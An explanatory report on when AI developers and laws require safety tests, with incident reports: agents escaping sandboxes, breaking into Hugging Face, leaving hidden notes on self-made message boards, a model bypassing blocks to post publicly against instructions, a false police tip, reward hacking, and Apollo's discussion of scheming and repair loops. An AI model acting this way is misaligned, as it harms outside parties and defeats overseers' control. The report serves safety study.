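Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models, but its later system cards don't make clear whether it did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has no section on a review before internal use. Neither does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. In each pair, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic may have continued the review without giving it a section of its own.

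It is also unclear whether the model that followed in November was reviewed before internal use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the evidence that Anthropic used for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, including monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and tests by outsiders. It does not mention such a review, though a short news article could easily leave one out.

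The cards do show that Anthropic continued to test unfinished models. In June, the company reported that staff had used snapshots of Mythos 5 heavily before release, and that some outside users had tried them too. It also sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour throughout reinforcement learning. Older Claude models summarised these records and rated how worrying they were, and researchers read the summaries at many points during training. This screening takes little extra work because training produces the records anyway.

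A case from September shows what such monitoring can achieve. Fairly early in the training of Mythos 5.1, researchers noticed that some computer-use exercises rewarded bad behaviour. The model would reach a login screen without having been given a password, and could earn a reward by guessing common ones. Anthropic then built a separate test without this fault to see whether the habit had spread. All of its released models tried to guess passwords in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 did something more serious in about 20% of its attempts.

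Anthropic then checked all its computer-use exercises. About half either encouraged cheating or made it easy, and the company removed these from future training runs. The early discovery should therefore help later models more than the one in which researchers found the problem. A developer that wants the full benefit of an early test has to be willing to pause the current run while it repairs the training data.

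In September, Anthropic reported that its automated audit still had a weakness from April, relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Outside testers, rather than the company's own evaluations, had also caught recent cases of models going beyond the limits of a test.

By November, Anthropic had results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, and the test was much closer to the earlier failures. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested,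 so it may behave worse in real use than it did in these scenarios.

### OpenAI's two kinds of test

OpenAI has two tiers of capability tests and a procedure for moving a model from one to the other. Its *scalable evaluations* are automated. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance an *indicative threshold*, which is a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Its *deep dives* are in-depth evaluations, such as red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations.

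Every model that the framework covers goes through the full set of scalable evaluations before deployment. Staff put the results, and anything that might affect how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached the dangerous level, or it can ask for a deep dive.

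If the threshold on a biology test were 60% and a model scored 72%, the group could order a study of whether beginners do better with the model's help, which might take weeks. Or it could accept that the model is dangerous and recommend safeguards immediately, saving the cost of the study. If the model scored 55%, the group could clear it without further tests. The group therefore sends a high-scoring model to the experts when it wants more evidence, not automatically. OpenAI's leadership can reject any of the group's recommendations.

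Because a low score can end testing, OpenAI tries to avoid missing dangers by testing a low-refusal version of the model with the best tools available and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also plans periodic deep dives to check that the scalable evaluations are working, which is the closest the framework comes to the drug industry's validation studies. OpenAI has to include some models that scored below the threshold in these deep dives, because if experts found a dangerous ability in one of them, it would know that the threshold was too high or the test too narrow.

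OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes a model it has already cleared, unless it has reason to expect a big gain in ability. This is reasonable for tests of what a model knows, but it would be a poor rule for tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, because even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

The timing also depends on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI defines a High level and a Critical level of capability in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches that level in hacking, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, so OpenAI needs the hacking test results before that use begins. At the Critical level, a model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development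 until it has worked out what they should be. OpenAI has since changed how it handles unreleased models after an incident in July 2026.

### When the law requires a test

The European Union and California both have laws that affect when developers test. These laws use the amount of computation in training mainly to decide which developers they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning a danger on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

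As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to send its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks for two levels of assessment. During development, signatories run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points they set themselves, such as a date, an amount of computing, a new stage of development, or a decision to give more people access. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

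Before putting a model on the European market, signatories must complete a full assessment. They identify and analyse the risks, decide whether these are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. They do not have to repeat earlier work that still applies, so testing during development can reduce the work left at the end.

The Code lets developers choose their own trigger points, which weakens it. A company could test only at the end of pretraining and again after post-training, and argue that it had used development stages as its triggers. The full assessment is also due only before the model reaches the market, and staff may have been using the model for months by then.

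SB 53 deals with internal use more directly by requiring large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal as well as external deployment. A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not prescribe a particular test or waiting period, so a company could put this rule into practice with a review like Anthropic's 24-hour one or with something much weaker.

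Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule given to the office in writing. These summaries could reveal a pattern across several models, but they may come too late to affect a particular release. If Anthropic had sent one just before staff began using Mythos Preview, the next quarterly summary would have been due almost seven weeks after the model's announcement.

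California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including through fines. In September, Anthropic named SB 53 and the EU Code among the rules its compliance framework was designed to meet. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues warn that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the threat of a fine could discourage a company from promising tests on fixed dates.

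| Developer or law | Test | When it happens | Who reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | Automated capability tests | On several snapshots, including release candidates | Internal experts, then the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | Expert red-teaming and uplift studies | On one earlier helpful-only snapshot | Internal experts, then the Responsible Scaling Officer |
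| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | 24-hour alignment review | Before wide internal use | Research leaders |
| OpenAI | Scalable evaluations | Before each covered deployment, and sometimes at a checkpoint | Safety Advisory Group, then company leadership |
| OpenAI | Deep dives | When the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | Safety Advisory Group, then company leadership |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Early-warning tests | Before a model is likely to reach a Critical Capability Level | Internal review bodies |
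| EU Code of Practice | Lighter evaluations | At trigger points during development | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Full risk assessment | Before the model goes on the European market | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments set out in the developer's own framework | Before release or extensive internal use | The developer, with summaries on internal use sent to the state |

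## Incident reports: harm that came before any release test

Most company policies and laws put the fullest safety tests just before release. For cars and toys this makes sense, because they rarely hurt anyone until customers start using them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that powerful AI models are different, because a developer can put the public at risk just by having one or by using it internally. It describes three dangers:

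- Someone could steal the model and use it to do harm.
- Employees could misuse it, perhaps before anyone outside the company knew that it existed.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. This could happen during internal use or even during training.

Theft is the hardest of these to prevent by testing, because the risk begins as soon as the weights exist. A developer worried about theft therefore needs strong security and a forecast of the model's capabilities before training it.

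METR wanted developers to make such forecasts and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use. METR still considered release tests necessary. Anthropic later tested Mythos Preview for dangerous capabilities before using it widely inside the company.

METR's argument was hypothetical, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases of models acting outside their instructions during training, tests and internal use. None of the cases below involved stolen weights or misuse by employees, so they are evidence only for the danger of unintended goals and actions.

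### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have covered it.

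In the hacking test, ExploitGym, a model tries to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The first warning signs had appeared during training, two months before the breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
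|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left notes for one another in a shared software store, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents searching OpenAI's internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff on call traced the activity to the test and decided that they did not need to stop it |
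| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the software store, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day to ask about its own data |
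| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests, linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July |

OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to act before the breach. On 27 June, the alert even reached people who could have stopped the test, but nobody had to resolve it before the test could continue.

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

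OpenAI later searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received a high reward. Agents also began to share more information that they were supposed to keep to themselves.

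These persistent agents then faced tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face after finding the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it.

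Screening the training records in May or June might have caught the trend. Anthropic used older models to screen records this way while training Mythos 5. But OpenAI's researchers already knew what to look for when they searched, and someone reading the same records in June could easily have missed it.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for bad behaviour. They covered many of its large reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

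That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An extra day would have helped only if someone had used it to stop the test, but staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI has since changed its response to the most serious alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on call on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule they would have been expected to pause it, provided that the alert had been classed as one of the most serious.

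The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in hacking, where OpenAI's own framework requires a halt.

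Monitoring is now required for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as running the monitored model. For tests that use $1 million of compute, that would be $200,000. The monitoring would pay for itself if it prevented a 1% chance of a $20 million incident. It is much more expensive than a quiz on dangerous biology, but a quiz could not have detected agents breaking into another company's servers.

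### A model that did not give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring, and they saw bad behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest instructions said to submit them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent about an hour finding a way out and then submitted its results on the website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method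 and used it in their own entries.

The old tests suited models that stopped when they met an obstacle. Many of the safety controls also checked one action at a time, but this model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable and together led to something its user would never have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

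Replaying old failures gives little information about new ones. Still, this went far better than the Hugging Face incident, probably in part because OpenAI monitored the model from the first day of internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that ran without the company's reasoning monitors.

### Live websites in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic reported milder cases in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and limits on their web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

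In the best-known case, in July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal details but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

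The tip was false, but the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and the police learned of it in October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

An earlier release test would not have prevented this incident, because Haiku 4.5 had already been on sale since October 2025. The mistake was letting a model improvise on live websites without telling it to leave the forms alone. In another case, an unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. It submitted the real form instead, after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

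### Late tests, wrong tests and unsafe tests

Earlier testing would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. It might have helped with the model that attacked Hugging Face, if OpenAI had checked in June, before giving the model hacking tasks, whether it would stay within its limits. OpenAI now says it will test models' alignment throughout development, even for models that only its own staff will use.

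OpenAI's tests missed the long-horizon model's behaviour because they gave a persistent model too little time and opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI could have run the same tests a month earlier and still missed it.

ExploitGym measured roughly what OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI ran it in unsafe conditions. Running it earlier in the same sandbox would only have caused the harm sooner. Agents had already taken control of the software store during an ExploitGym run in June.

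Safer conditions can limit the damage even when a model misbehaves. In July, the AI Security Institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a hacking test of OpenAI models. It stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI. Anthropic has built a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

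The risk of a test depends largely on what the model can do while taking it. A model needs no tools to answer multiple-choice questions or complete sentences, so developers can safely run these tests on almost any checkpoint. Developers need a secure sandbox and live monitoring before they run hacking tests or long computer tasks, and early checkpoints may need stricter safeguards because they have had less safety training.

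Cutting off internet access during a test prevents another false police tip, but it also makes the test less realistic, so testers may miss problems that appear only when a model can reach real websites. Copies of websites would help, if testers make sure that the model cannot reach the originals from them.

### How common such incidents are

A few incidents cannot show how often models cause harm before release. The companies may not have found every case, and the ones they did find happened under unusual conditions.

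Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the apparent rate of incidents depends on what is counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. In August it found transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

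Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk from a new model. The smaller search concentrated on the tests most likely to go wrong, and the larger one included many transcripts in which the model had little chance to do this kind of harm.

The four incidents were not independent either, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The incidents look more like repeated results of one mistake than four separate warnings about Claude's behaviour.

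Companies also find more incidents when they look for them. The first three incidents dated back as far as April, but Anthropic found them in a review that it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach.

Published incidents are a minimum count, because some become public only when outsiders discover them. In September, researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known about the episode for weeks.

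The Hugging Face test is also a poor guide to everyday use because its agents had very hard tasks, fewer safeguards and, in some cases, far more time to reason than customers' models get. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. Even if attacks were rare in everyday use, internal tests could still be dangerous, because developers run many thousands of them and one successful attack was enough to give other agents a way in.

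### Examining the whole training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders study both the finished model and how the developer trained it. It mainly addresses the risk of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Apollo argues that a finished model can conceal scheming only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to work out what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be clumsier or easier to read. Halfway through training, for example, a model might write that it should behave well for now so that nobody changes its goals. By the end it might have stopped writing such things but kept the goals.

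Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks the possibility is enough to justify looking for it then. The Hugging Face incident offers some support, since OpenAI found early signs of the behaviour in its training records. But those agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a good test of the final model could probably have caught them too.

Apollo describes three levels of access for the outside assessors:

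- **Checkpoint evaluations:** The assessors test the model's checkpoints. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them, or give them direct access so that they can follow up anything odd.
- **Data inspections:** They examine the examples, tasks and rewards used in post-training, and the model's attempts at the tasks. This can show whether training actually rewarded a bad habit, which a separate test cannot.
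- **Process reviews:** The developer gives them a record of the problems it noticed during training and what it did about each one.

A process review would have been useful after the Hugging Face breach. METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focused on how the agents behaved and worked together. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decisions staff made in May and June.

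Like the embedded evaluators described earlier, these assessors could work while training continues, so Apollo expects no delay to releases. But a developer that doesn't have to wait for the findings can ignore them more easily, so a serious finding would still need to trigger a pause.

### When repairs weaken a test

Each change a developer makes to the training data or rewards in response to bad test results may be sensible, but Apollo warns that many rounds of such changes amount to training the model to pass the test. A later pass is then weaker evidence that the model is safe.

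Suppose a model fails a test for deception. Each round of repairs has a 30% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of teaching the model to pass while the fault remains, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. After one round, the chance of a hidden fault is 10%. If the developer repeats the repairs until the model passes, for up to five rounds, the model has a 92% chance of passing, but the chance of a hidden fault rises to 23%. Asking more questions of the same kind would not reveal the fault, because the model has learned to answer them.

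The problem is especially serious for tests that involve reading a model's reasoning. If researchers see an alarming plan and respond by training the model on more pleasant-looking reasoning, the model may drop the plan or just stop writing it down. Apollo argues that after enough rounds, this becomes hard to distinguish from training directly on the reasoning that the monitors rely on.

Developers still have reason to fix faults. OpenAI found that improving its long-horizon model's results on tests based on real failures also made the model safer in use. The evidence for this came from observing the model at work, not from its scores on the tests it had been improved to pass. Developers can keep some tests entirely separate from the repair process, and outsiders could learn from a process review how many rounds of repairs came before a pass.

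### Trade secrets and untried methods

Apollo's proposal would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets to assessors. Some, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk, so the developer could protect them by having assessors work on its own computers and strictly limiting how much data they could take away. Other secrets, such as a new training method, fit into a few sentences. Once an assessor has learned one, the developer has little protection beyond a confidentiality agreement.

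The methods are also immature. Apollo says that nobody has yet seen a real case of the kind of scheming it worries about, so researchers cannot check whether their tests would detect one. Researchers also don't know how many repairs are too many. Without proven methods, developers have little reason to open their training runs to outsiders. Outsiders depend on developers' goodwill for access, and they cannot develop the methods without that access.

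Apollo suggests that developers start small, for example by sharing only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or by letting assessors practise on an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value. A developer could also run the assessors' search instructions on its own data and return only the scores, though assessors would probably need to see some of the data to improve their searches. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard.

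The paper calls on developers to begin immediately by running outside evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints. This is the easiest step, but it has limits. OpenAI concluded from its long-horizon model that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," and recommends combining tests with limited, closely monitored use and the ability to pause. The tests that now cover that model's failures did not exist until OpenAI's staff saw the model misbehave.
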